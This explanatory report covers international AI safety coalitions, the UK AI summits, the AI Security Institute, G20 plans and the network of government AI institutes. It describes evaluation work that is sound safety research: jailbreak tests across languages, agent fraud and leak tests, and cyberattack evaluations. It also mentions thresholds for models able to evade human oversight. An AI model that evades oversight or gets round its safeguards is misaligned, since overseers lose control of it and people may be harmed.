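# Who can convene international coalitions on AI safety standards, and what gives them that power

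## What convening a coalition on AI safety standards involves

An AI safety standard is a shared specification of how to test, document or manage AI systems for safety. It can be voluntary or legally binding. Since 2023, governments, standards bodies, research institutes and AI companies have tried to agree on such standards across borders, mostly for frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time). No world authority can order these parties to take part, so someone has to invite them. The states and organisations that accept and then publicly commit to a common text or programme of work form a coalition.

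Two coalitions signed declarations within a week of each other in November 2026. On 9 November, President Emmanuel Macron of France gathered governments and AI companies, and six governments and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI safety and security, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments. On 15 November, ten governments, led by the United States, signed the San Francisco Declaration on protecting AI supply chains.

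Washington could offer the prospect of a place in the supply chain. In the declaration, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces, the signatories recognise the importance of "mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies" and propose five working groups, including one on supply-chain cooperation. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state who convened the signing, has told an audience at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, that American-led systems must become the global default. The declaration contains no promise of chips, but a government that hopes to buy advanced ones has an obvious reason to attend when Washington asks.

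Macron could offer guests at his meeting mainly the chance to meet one another. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026), about fifty people took part, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, the researcher Yoshua Bengio, officials of the United Nations and the US Treasury secretary. France is also home to the developer Mistral AI and belongs to the European Union's single market, but the Paris Call does not make access to either depend on signing it.

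### Four things that go by the name of standard

The word "standard" has several meanings even within the Paris Call. Its signatories want common technical standards, rigorous evaluation standards, and compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. The developers among them also make promises of their own. Saying that a coalition has "agreed on standards" is therefore ambiguous unless the kind of standard is specified.

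A *formal technical standard* is a document that a recognised standards body, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), adopts through its own procedure of drafting, comment and voting. Companies may ignore it unless a contract or a law refers to it.

An *evaluation method* is narrower. It sets out how to run an evaluation, which is a structured test of what an AI model can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards work. The method covers the tasks, the tools the model may use, the number of attempts and the scoring. Many of the governments' own methods come from AI safety institutes, which are government-backed technical offices that evaluate advanced AI (several have dropped "safety" from their names). A group of these institutes compares methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), which was called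 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025.

A *company commitment* is a developer's public promise about its own conduct. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) examines the most elaborate of these, the developers' safety policies. Anthropic has its AI Safety Levels, OpenAI its High and Critical thresholds, and Google DeepMind its Critical Capability Levels. Each scheme ties stricter safeguards to a capability that the developer has measured in its model. A company can change its own policy. Mengesha also notes that Anthropic's policy allows for lower safeguards if another developer passes a threshold without the stricter ones.

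A *legal requirement* applies to developers whether or not they agreed to it, and a public authority can punish those who disregard it.

A single test can take all four forms in turn. In an invented example, an AI safety institute wants to know whether a model could break into a company's network. It builds a simulated office network, gives the model control of one computer, and counts an attempt as a success if the model copies a file from a protected server without human help. The institute runs 50 attempts, each with the same tools and computing budget, and the model succeeds in 12 of them, or 24%. At this stage the test is an evaluation method, which nobody is obliged to follow and the institute can change at short notice.

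A developer now writes the test into its safety policy. If a new model succeeds in more than 20% of attempts, the developer will not release it to the public until stronger safeguards are in place. Uncertainty in the score, which hardly mattered before, now matters a great deal because the score can delay a release. If a model succeeds in 24% of 50 attempts, the standard error is the square root of (0.24 × 0.76 / 50), or about 6 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 12% to 36%, with the threshold well inside it. Even 200 attempts, which would halve the interval, would leave 20% just inside. Another laboratory that allowed the same model fewer tools might well report a lower score.

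A standards committee can specify how to test a model, including the minimum number of attempts, which tools the model gets, whether its safeguards stay on, and how to report uncertainty. Once a standards body adopts these rules, laboratories in London and Tokyo can produce comparable results, though neither has to follow them. A legislature or regulator can then require developers to submit results under that standard before they release a model, and fine those who refuse.

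Methods do not have to go through these stages in order. A regulator can put an institute's test directly into its guidance, and many tests are never used outside the laboratory that wrote them. The more parties a test binds, the harder it becomes to revise when newer models make it outdated.

### Convening, brokerage and weight

*Convening power* is the ability to get others to attend a meeting or join a process when they are free to refuse. A regulator that summons a company under threat of a fine is using a different sort of power, because the company is not free to refuse.

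Mengesha gives a reason why parties don't assemble without a convener, even if everybody would gain from common standards. Safety measures benefit everyone, but the burden falls on whoever slows down or pays for standby capacity, so each party is tempted to wait for the others. He also cites climate experiments in which players had to pool enough money to avert a catastrophe. When they were unsure where the catastrophic threshold lay, contributions collapsed, even among players who wanted to cooperate, because each expected the others to contribute less. Although a convener cannot say where the danger begins, it can tell each party who else is coming, which removes part of the uncertainty about other people's intentions.

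*Information brokerage* is influence gained by passing knowledge between parties who have little direct contact or trust. An institute that has tested several rival developers' models could warn one developer about a flaw the others would never have mentioned.

*Material weight* consists of resources that others need or fear losing, such as a large market, advanced chips, computing power or leading AI models. Both states and companies can have it.

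How far the power to convene can substitute for material power is disputed. The question has practical importance for *middle powers*, states that have diplomatic and economic influence but do not lead in frontier AI. In practice, this means any such state other than the United States and China. *Pragmatic pluralism* (Turobov, Coyle and Harding, 2025) analyses 327 official documents from the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, the African Union and the G20, and concludes that power over governance lies in convening the conversation rather than in monopolising the technology. The documents show that four very different forums arrived at the same ten priorities. They are weaker evidence of power, because official documents record what governments were willing to say together, and a forum can issue them for years without changing what any developer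 does.

Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, also favour many overlapping forums over a single global body, but they say that forums with broad membership have less common ground to work with. On military uses of AI, they argue, no wider consensus is possible unless the United States and China agree first. If they are right, a middle power could bring many countries together on military AI and still be unable to secure a wider consensus without that agreement.

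The political scientist Oran Young drew an older and closely related set of distinctions. In *Political Leadership and Regime Formation* (1991) he asked how governments come to agree on international regimes, the standing rules and procedures for a particular problem, and he described three kinds of leader:

- A *structural leader* turns power resources into bargaining leverage and presses others to accept terms.
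- An *entrepreneurial leader* uses negotiating skill to frame the issues and put together deals that willing parties can accept.
- An *intellectual leader* produces ideas that shape how the participants understand the problem and their options, usually over a longer period than a single negotiation.

Material weight is closely related to structural leadership, which means using that weight. A country that dominates chip production but never uses its position to make an offer or a threat has material weight but does not exercise structural leadership.

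Convening power only partly overlaps with entrepreneurial leadership. Young's entrepreneur works once bargaining is under way, whereas convening power concerns the earlier step of getting people to come. This can take no skill, as when invitations go out in the name of a country that holds a rotating presidency, or it can take material power, as in San Francisco. Convening power is therefore better understood as an effect with several possible causes, and the cause has to be identified for each convener.

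Information brokerage is the hardest role to fit into Young's types of leadership. A broker may pass on other people's ideas without having any of its own, and the researchers who first proposed tying safeguards to measured capabilities exercised intellectual leadership even if they never carried messages between governments. A skilled broker may well become an entrepreneurial leader, since it knows what each side would accept. Young was also writing about individuals, whereas most conveners of AI coalitions are organisations. This affects how long influence lasts, because a secretariat remains after a president leaves office.

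### A broker among five

A small network illustrates the value and fragility of brokerage. Suppose institutes A and B are in contact with each other, and so are institutes C and D, but A and B have no contact with C and D. E alone is in contact with all four. Of the six possible pairs among A, B, C and D, four can communicate only through E.

Suppose A discovers a flaw in a cyber test that C is about to use. C will hear of it only if E passes it on. E learns what each side knows before the other side does, decides what to pass on and when, and is the natural host if the four want to meet. The sociologist Ronald Burt called gaps like the one between the two pairs "structural holes", and E's influence comes from being the link across one.

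Now A and C start talking directly.

| Pair | Route at first | Route once A and C talk | E's share of the shortest routes, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | direct | direct | 0, 0 |
| C–D | direct | direct | 0, 0 |
| A–C | only through E | direct | 1, 0 |
| A–D | only through E | through E or C | 1, ½ |
| B–C | only through E | through E or A | 1, ½ |
| B–D | only through E | through E, or through A and then C | 1, 1 |

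A single new contact cuts the number of pairs that depend on E from four to none. E can no longer hold anything back from anyone, provided A and C are willing to pass messages along. The sum of the last column, which network analysts call betweenness centrality, falls from 4 to 2. It does not fall to zero because E is still on a shortest route for three pairs, including B and D, for whom it remains the quickest link.

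The model counts contacts but not trust. If C doubts A's results unless E vouches for them, E keeps some influence even after A and C have met. Still, the example shows a tension between brokerage and convening. A broker benefits while the parties stay apart, but a convener brings them together, and they may then find they can manage without it.

Something like this may have happened between Australia and Canada, both founding members of the institutes' network. They led joint work there on the risks of AI-generated content and then, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, agreed to exchange evaluation methods and tools directly through their own safety institutes. The network has probably lost little, since the two governments also committed to supporting internationally recognised evaluation practice. A broker's loss can also benefit everyone else, as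 Kerry and colleagues count redundancy among the strengths of networked governance because information still gets through when one hub fails.

### From attendance to implementation

A coalition must go through three stages to produce a result: *attendance* (who came), *commitment* (who signed) and *implementation* (who followed the text). Convening power secures attendance but doesn't guarantee commitment or implementation.

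Governments can attend a meeting without committing to what it produces. In Paris, the US Treasury secretary attended but the United States did not sign. The number of governments that did sign is uncertain. A Dutch list names nine, the same nine whose leaders took part in the meeting, while a statement from the Canadian prime minister's office names six. That statement, as reported in Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026), also described the call as open to new signatories, so the longer list may simply be the later one. If it instead counts everybody who was present, it overstates the number of signatories by half. A convener's material power does not guarantee commitment either. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* counted 24 member countries, plus the European Union and Taiwan, in the American initiative behind the San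 Francisco Declaration, which ten governments signed.

Mengesha describes the gap between commitment and implementation as a problem of cheap talk, a term from game theory. Announcing a promise requires no sacrifice, so the announcement alone reveals little about whether anyone will keep it. He suggests that companies post bonds, which they would lose if they failed to act when their own declared triggers were met. The more usual remedy is *verification*, in which others check that a party is doing what it agreed to do. What they can check depends on the kind of standard. An inspector can ask for the test report that a law requires, but it is much harder to establish that a government has "reinforced cooperation". Even perfect compliance doesn't show that an agreement changed anyone's behavior, because signatories sometimes promise only what they were already doing.

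Five questions bring these points to bear on any particular coalition:

1. Who called the others together?
2. Who came?
3. What did they agree?
4. Who stayed out?
5. What followed?

The answer to the fourth question can matter more than the list of signatories, because the absent parties may hold the models or chips that the text covers. Google, Meta and the governments of the United States and China were missing from the Paris Call when BetaKit reported on it. The fifth question takes time to answer, and there is almost no evidence so far for declarations signed in November 2026.

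## Britain and the AI summits

Britain held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. On 1 November, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration on the risks of frontier models. Britain had no market on the scale of America's or China's to offer. Of the companies that built the leading models, only Google DeepMind had its headquarters in London, and its parent company was American.

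In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), the signatories accepted that frontier AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and were most worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They promised to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, develop policies in their own countries and meet again in 2024. They took on no duty to test or withhold a model, and the phrases "as appropriate" and "where appropriate" appear five times in total. The lack of binding duties partly explains why so many governments signed, although two governments refused to sign a similarly undemanding text in Paris in 2025.

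### How Britain filled the room

The timing of the 2023 summit helped Britain bring governments together. According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), participants expected considerably more powerful models within a year and believed there was little time to act. Britain published five objectives on 4 September and a discussion paper on frontier risks on 25 October. On 30 October President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI, and the G7 countries released a code of conduct for developers. Ministers were therefore already dealing with frontier AI when the summit opened, but the G7 did not include China.

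British officials also had the text ready before the discussions began. Computer Weekly's *AI Summit* reported that the declaration came out in the opening hours, signed by every government present. Deciding to attend must have been nearly the same as deciding to sign, because ministers who travelled to Bletchley would have known what their countries were about to endorse.

The summit's agenda was narrow: four of the five objectives concerned frontier risks and what to do about them, and the fifth was to showcase beneficial uses. Only a few of the 28 countries had a company that built frontier models, so a promise about such models committed most of them to very little. The declaration also covers human rights, bias, privacy and the digital divide, so governments that cared mainly about access to AI could find their concern in it. In the chair's summary, Britain also acknowledged others'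 projects by name, including China's Global AI Governance Initiative and the African Union's planned strategy.

The November 2023 summit left a list of harder questions for later summits. Some participants wanted to turn voluntary commitments into law. Others suggested that developers should have to prove certain models safe before deployment, or that governments should test models early in training. Participants also debated open-source models without reaching a position. Britain would probably have lost signatures if it had insisted on settling any of these questions at the time.

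Britain could offer access to company heads, which most governments could not. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had received the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street in May 2023. Ministers later told the UK Parliament that they had encouraged developers to publish their safety policies before the summit. Seven did so on 27 October. About 150 people attended the summit, few enough that a minister from a country without an AI industry could question the heads of AI companies.

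Inviting China was the most contested choice. Some of Sunak's own party objected, and he answered that no serious strategy could leave out a leading AI power. China took part in the first day and signed the general declaration. On the second day Britain brought together a smaller group, without China, to discuss testing. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), this group consisted of ten countries, the EU and ten companies. It agreed that governments should test the next generation of models before release, which went much further than anything in the declaration. Dividing the programme this way made China's invitation easier for Washington to accept, because the United States could sign the declaration alongside China without discussing American companies' unreleased models in front of Chinese officials.

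Britain had American help with the Bletchley summit. The US government wanted it to succeed, and Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, used it to announce an American AI safety institute and a partnership with the new British one. If the United States had stayed away, the company heads and several allies might well have done the same. Bletchley is good evidence that a middle power can arrange a meeting that the United States and China both find useful, but much weaker evidence that it can bring them to one they would rather avoid.

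### From Seoul to New Delhi

On the first morning, Britain's digital secretary, Michelle Donelan, announced that South Korea and France would host the next two summits. This gave both governments a stake in the series and control of the agenda.

| Summit | Who came | Who signed the main text | Safety in that text | Host's own aims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | About 150 people, from 28 countries, the EU, companies and civil society | All 28 countries and the EU | Joint study of frontier risks; national policies based on risk | Agreement on frontier risks and a process for further talks |
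| Seoul, May 2024 | A small leaders' session, then ministers from at least 27 countries and the EU | 27 countries and the EU | A promise to agree thresholds for severe risk | Safety, innovation and inclusivity together |
| Paris, February 2025 | Participants from over 100 countries | 57 countries, plus the EU and other organisations | Three sentences, without thresholds | Public-interest AI, open models, energy and jobs |
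| New Delhi, February 2026 | Delegations from over 100 countries | 86 countries and two international organisations, at the first count | Voluntary work towards secure, trustworthy and robust AI | Wider access to AI, and economic and social benefit |

The governments became more specific in Seoul. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*, ministers promised to agree on thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without mitigation. Their examples included a model that could evade human oversight and one that could help a non-state group develop chemical or biological weapons. Donelan said companies would set the level of risk beyond which they would not release a model, and governments would decide where risk became severe. Sixteen companies agreed to set such limits in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, signed at the same summit.

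The list of signatories had changed slightly since Bletchley. Mexico and New Zealand were new, while China, Brazil and Ireland did not sign again. At a leaders' session the day before, ten countries and the EU had signed a separate declaration and a plan for cooperation between safety institutes. The same inner group had discussed testing on Bletchley's second day, and its members later made up much of the network of institutes.

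Governments have since applied their own thresholds, which can be very different from what the ministers described. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train it. European legislators had agreed on that number before the Seoul summit. It measures the size of the training run, which is easy to check but gives little indication of whether the model can help someone make a weapon. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* explains that, under a June 2026 White House executive order, a classified threshold determines which models the US government can preview, on a voluntary basis, before any other trusted partner. Other countries cannot compare their own tests with a threshold they are not allowed to see. Both thresholds have practical uses, but neither is the collective definition of severe risk that 27 governments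 and the EU promised.

In February 2025, France and India chaired the Paris summit, by then renamed the AI Action Summit. The final text, reproduced in Digital Watch's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), has six numbered paragraphs, one of them mostly about safety. In that paragraph the signatories commend the earlier summits, note the voluntary commitments and promise further work on transparency and information integrity. They do not mention biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. They also announce a platform for public-interest AI, an observatory on AI's energy use and a network to study its effects on jobs.

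China signed the Paris summit's declaration, but the United States and Britain did not, for nearly opposite reasons. A British government spokesperson said that Britain agreed with much of the text but that it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address harder questions of national security. Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities rather than its safety, and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry. Britain's complaint fits the text, which covers only civil uses of AI and leaves out the misuse that had worried ministers at Bletchley. But Britain had signed looser language in 2023, and the American refusal probably played some part in its decision. Three days after the summit ended, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

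At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi a year later, India focused mainly on access to computing power and data for developing countries, and on uses of AI in areas such as health and farming. The United States, China and Britain all endorsed the summit's declaration, which was entirely voluntary. American officials still rejected any global governance of AI, so their endorsement reflects how little the declaration required more than a change of mind. Switzerland is to host the next summit, in Geneva in 2027.

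### Whether growth weakened the series

Wider membership may have weakened the summits' focus on safety. As the signatories grew from 28 countries to 57 and then 86, the commitments on safety shrank, which is consistent with Kerry and colleagues' point that broad forums have less common ground. At Seoul, the smallest group of signatories, which did not include China, made the most specific promise of the series.

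The Paris statement's three sentences on safety were written before the summit began. The Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) reproduces a draft from 7 February 2025, three days before the summit. The draft leaves the number of participating countries blank, but its sentences on safety match the final version word for word. So the delegations did not negotiate weaker language on safety during the two-day summit. Perhaps the co-chairs, France and India, had cut stronger language earlier because they expected objections. It seems more likely that they, like Britain before them, wrote the agenda they wanted, and neither wanted a summit mostly about catastrophic risk. The change of government in Washington a few weeks earlier also pushed the agenda away from that subject.

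The other reading is that the series lasted because it grew. Few countries would spend money and prestige on hosting a summit to promote another country's agenda, and a meeting that discussed only frontier risk might have run out of hosts after Seoul. Of the 57 countries that signed in Paris, 35 had not been at Bletchley. Only 19 countries signed all of the first three texts, and the United States, China and Britain were not among them, so the original group was not staying very united on its own.

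This argument is persuasive about the meetings but less so about safety standards, because a summit can continue after losing its original subject. The technical work went on in smaller bodies, chiefly the institutes' network and the expert group behind the International AI Safety Report. Growth probably kept the summits going, but by 2025 governments had stopped using them to try to settle how to test frontier models.

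### What the AI Security Institute gives Britain

Britain launched its institute, usually called AISI, at Bletchley and kept it through two changes of prime minister. The AI Security Institute reports £66 million a year in funding and more than 100 technical staff. It has priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. The government set aside £240 million for it in June 2025, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. In October 2026 the Treasury added £120 million, partly for developing technical standards (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). The Treasury did not say what period the new money covers, so it cannot be converted into an annual figure.

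Pre-release access to models is hard to buy. In *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* (2026), Luke Cavanaugh of GovAI, a research institute on AI governance, and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, call AISI the anchor of British influence. They note that it was the only body outside the United States to get early access to Anthropic's Mythos models. AISI published its evaluation of the Mythos preview in April 2026. The model was the first to complete the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. With so few attempts, the 95% interval for its success rate runs from about 7% to 65%, but even one success showed that the model could complete the attack. In July, AISI warned that evaluations with small computing budgets can underestimate what a model can do, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated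 by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). Any common standard for cyber tests would have to address this risk of underestimation.

Early access gives AISI more information to pass between rival developers and allied governments than almost any other public body has. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, thinks AISI has more overall capacity than its American counterpart.

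However, AISI's access to models before release depends on developers' goodwill. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without giving it to AISI first, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The newspaper called it the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch, and reported that comparable American organisations did get access. Anthropic gave no public reason. This may have been an isolated case, since AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release at about the same time.

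Even a company willing to share its models with AISI may not be free to do so. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign access to its two most powerful models. Britain asked for an exemption and the US government refused, as reported in The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. The restrictions were temporary, but two parties had now shown that they could cut off AISI's access, and Britain could do little to stop either.

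Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, a London think tank, concludes that any British strategy relying on AISI for more than two years is "unserious". He expects the US government to treat its lead in AI increasingly as a security asset, and to suspect foreign institutes of governing American technology. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, thinks governments should make independent testing compulsory. Ministers have threatened to legislate if developers are not open about new models. A British law could apply to models sold in Britain, but developers could respond by releasing models there later or not at all. Developers would take the threat more seriously if other countries passed similar laws.

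If AISI's access shrinks, it can still test models after release, publish its methods and lend expertise to governments that have none. But it would lose the early knowledge that makes other governments turn to it first.

### The plan for the G20

Britain will hold the 2027 presidency of the G20, the forum of the world's largest economies, so it will issue the invitations to the summit whatever its standing in AI. The government confirmed this in November 2025 in *Growth and opportunity set to be at the heart of UK-hosted G20*, which listed its aims as growth, fair trade and investment. Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July 2026, put AI at the centre of the presidency instead. He told the UN General Assembly that September that Britain would be an "honest broker" in drawing up a single set of global principles and standards for frontier AI.

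Burnham wants to copy the method of the 2008 financial crisis. As ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026) reported, he recalled that the G20 had then formed small working groups, which agreed on principles for each country to implement. On 30 November he named the intended result the Manchester Compact, after the city that will host the leaders' summit on 27 and 28 November 2027. It would rest on four guardrails, set out in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*:

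- People can tell when an AI system is going wrong, and can step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public, for example in medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham asked AISI to publish details of new international standards before the G20 leaders meet in Florida in December 2026, and he offered its expertise to other countries. He also relied on an AISI letter whose writers described themselves as highly uncertain but believed that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. Head Topics' *UK PM Burnham warns AI could outpace human control* reports that Burnham accepted that the world could not wait until November 2027 to act.

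The comparison with 2008 has a weakness. The American president, George W. Bush, called the G20's leaders together for the first time that year, when every member was losing money. In 2026 President Donald Trump spoke at the General Assembly a few hours before Burnham and said that the United States "totally rejects" any globalist scheme to control AI. The G20 works by consensus, and holding its presidency does not guarantee that every member will attend. The American delegation stayed away from the 2025 Johannesburg summit, according to the Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance*.

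The United States has also used its own G20 presidency first, to promote its guidelines on AI, the Carolina Principles. All G20 members, including Britain, China and Russia, endorsed them in September 2026. According to Business Standard's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech*, the guidelines favour rules for individual sectors and advise against new regulatory bodies for AI. They are not binding, and they encourage governments and companies to vet new technology together, so Burnham could present independent testing by existing institutes as a continuation of them. A duty to report incidents would be harder to reconcile with the principles.

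On 4 December, King Charles III received executives from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon at Buckingham Palace to launch the Dumfries House Principles, under which developers and deployers should share responsibility for foreseeable harms. A constitutional monarch can neither regulate these companies nor sell them anything, so the launch is an unusually clear example of convening power without regulatory or commercial leverage. Executives attended and the industry backed the principles, but the wording is general and, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026), the principles are not designed to shape future regulation.

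If the whole G20 cannot agree, Britain could fall back on a regulatory "coalition of the willing", which the government has also raised. By the time of Burnham's UN speech, more than 20 countries had backed a Finnish and Norwegian initiative for global rules. Burnham did not sign it, but he promised to bring it into the G20 work. Darren Jones, a former cabinet minister, thought he should have signed. In LBC's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*, Jones attributes the government's caution partly to AISI's special access to American models, which gives Britain a reason to stay aligned with Washington. He proposed that Britain sign and then broker an agreement with the United States on how to apply the text.

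## The network of government AI institutes

Burnham's offer to be an honest broker depends largely on AISI, which meets its foreign counterparts in the network of government AI institutes. The network has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. They founded it in San Francisco in November 2024. All except Kenya had signed the leaders' declaration in Seoul six months earlier. Germany and Italy, which had also signed, take part only through the EU.

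The United States became chair of the network. According to *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety* (Jackson, 2024), the members signed a mission statement that commits them to cooperate on research, testing, interpreting test results and widening participation in safety science. They and several non-profit organisations also announced more than $11 million for research on the risks of AI-generated content.

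### What a network without authority can do

The network has no legal power over anyone. Just before the founding meeting, *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) noted that the network had no secretariat, no formal procedure for admitting members or making decisions, and no means of promoting compliance. British and American officials did most of the organising. The paper suggests that developers share sensitive information with the British and American institutes partly because they operate in those countries and feel pressure from the governments there. The network cannot apply such pressure. The paper also advised the network not to seek early access to models as a group, because some members have weaker cybersecurity and a leak could help others copy dangerous capabilities.

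The network's members can still usefully compare methods. If two institutes get different scores for the same model, they cannot tell whether the difference comes from the model or the test until they compare settings. Members can also divide up work that none could do alone, such as checking a model's answers in Telugu, Kiswahili and Farsi.

This kind of cooperation requires very little agreement on policy, so testers can work together even when their ministers disagree. Testers in Tokyo and Washington can both see that a scoring program has misread an answer, whatever their governments think about regulation. Adan and colleagues list information that institutes can exchange at low risk: how they are organized, which models they test and for what, which software they use, and what they count as an incident. They expect institutes to be more guarded about techniques for drawing out a model's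 full abilities and about results that bear on national security. They would keep the question of how much risk is acceptable out of the network altogether because it is a value judgement.

### Three joint tests

The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the first joint test in October and November 2024. They each tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone can download, so they needed nobody's permission. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) gives the scores on two public benchmarks, one of school mathematics problems and one of reading questions, some of which have no answer in the text.

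| Benchmark | Singapore | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, mathematics (% correct) | 89.9, corrected to 96.2 | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 96.4 ± 0.5 |
| SQuAD 2.0, reading (F1 score, out of 100) | 77.5 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

On mathematics, Singapore's first score was 6.5 points below the American one, about thirteen times the American margin of error, even though both teams had given the model the same eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The institutes shared their code, read the transcripts together, and traced the differences to their limits on the length of the model's output and to how their programs extracted the final answer. A model that reasons step by step writes its working before its answer. It scores zero on a problem it may have solved if the limit cuts off the text before the answer appears, or if a correct answer isn't in the format the program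 was written to extract.

The gap in reading scores had a different cause, and no correction could remove it. The American team asked the model to reason and spent extra time refining detailed instructions, while the other two teams gave it basic ones. Both approaches are valid, since basic instructions show roughly what a casual user would get and refined ones come closer to what a determined user could get. But if a developer's safety policy had set a trigger at a score of 80, the model would have crossed it only in the American test.

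The US institute also tested the model in fourteen languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. The worked examples were in English for every language tested, which may have widened the gap.

In a second test, in February 2025, the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts and put them to Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in ten languages (Vij, Chua and colleagues, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, 2026). The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (attempts to trick a model out of its safeguards). Singapore led the exercise and tested every language, though *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) lists Japan and Britain as joint leaders. Australia repeated the Mandarin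 test and Japan the Japanese one, with the same settings but slightly different computing environments.

Human annotators accepted an average of 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English. On jailbreaking, at least one of the models gave acceptable answers only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. On privacy, however, both models did worse in English than in their best non-English language. The institutes ran the tests only once per language, so small differences between languages mean little.

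A third AI model judged every answer before the human annotators did, and the more useful finding was that its verdicts differed from theirs in 18.9% of Japanese cases and 15.0% of Telugu ones. Often the tested model gave a warning followed by the harmful help, and the AI judge passed the answer because of the warning. For example, one user had a lock of a named man's hair and asked about running a DNA test on it. The tested model explained what the test would need and recommended legal advice. The AI judge passed this answer, but the human annotator failed it.

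Differences in local law also complicated the testing. Canada's institute reviewed the Cantonese answers by the standards of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, where T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* has been out of copyright since 2016. A prompt meant to elicit copyright infringement was therefore a request for something legal. An international standard can specify how to run such a test, but the acceptable answers will still vary by country.

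The third test, which the network published at its July 2025 meeting in Vancouver, dealt with agents, AI systems that plan and use software tools to carry out tasks. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes its two parts. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which covered nine languages. Some tasks were openly malicious, while others were harmless but contained a trap, such as a request to post a file of tweets, one of which included a password. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks, and France and South Korea reran parts of the test with other models, settings or instructions to the judge.

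The agents passed only about 40% of the tasks in English. In their best languages the two models reached roughly 57% and 35%, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, compared with highest scores of around 99% in the earlier conversational tests. An agent could also fail by refusing a harmless task or, in some scenarios, by being unable to operate the tools, so a less capable agent could score worse without doing more harm. The two AI judges disagreed with human annotators in about 23% and 28% of cases, usually because the judges were too lenient.

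Britain led the part on cyberattacks. The British, Australian and EU testers ran two open models from the same starting point, with ten attempts per task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the units of text a model processes) on each attempt. Each site then varied different settings. Increasing the randomness of the output made one model less accurate but hardly affected the other. Doubling the token limit produced almost no extra successes. UK AISI warned at the time that this might not hold for more capable models. It later found that small computing budgets can understate cyber risk, which suggests that the warning was right. Faults in the simulated computers affected 13% to 40% of the tasks the models failed.

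The reports on the second and third tests list nine participants, not including the United States, although Japan AISI's *Evaluation reports for the 2nd and 3rd joint testing exercise* refers to ten countries without listing them. The change of administration in Washington had left the network short of direction, and according to a Korea AISI document, the question of who would chair it was unresolved from the Paris summit in February 2025 until July. The other members ran two larger tests in the meantime, so the technical work could proceed without American participation, though it depended on models that their developers had already made available.

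### The name without "safety"

In December 2025 the US institute hosted a meeting of the members in San Diego, and the network took its present name. Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* says the new name reflects the network's changing priorities and the need for the science of measurement to keep up with AI. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said the network's mission was to make trust the foundation of progress.

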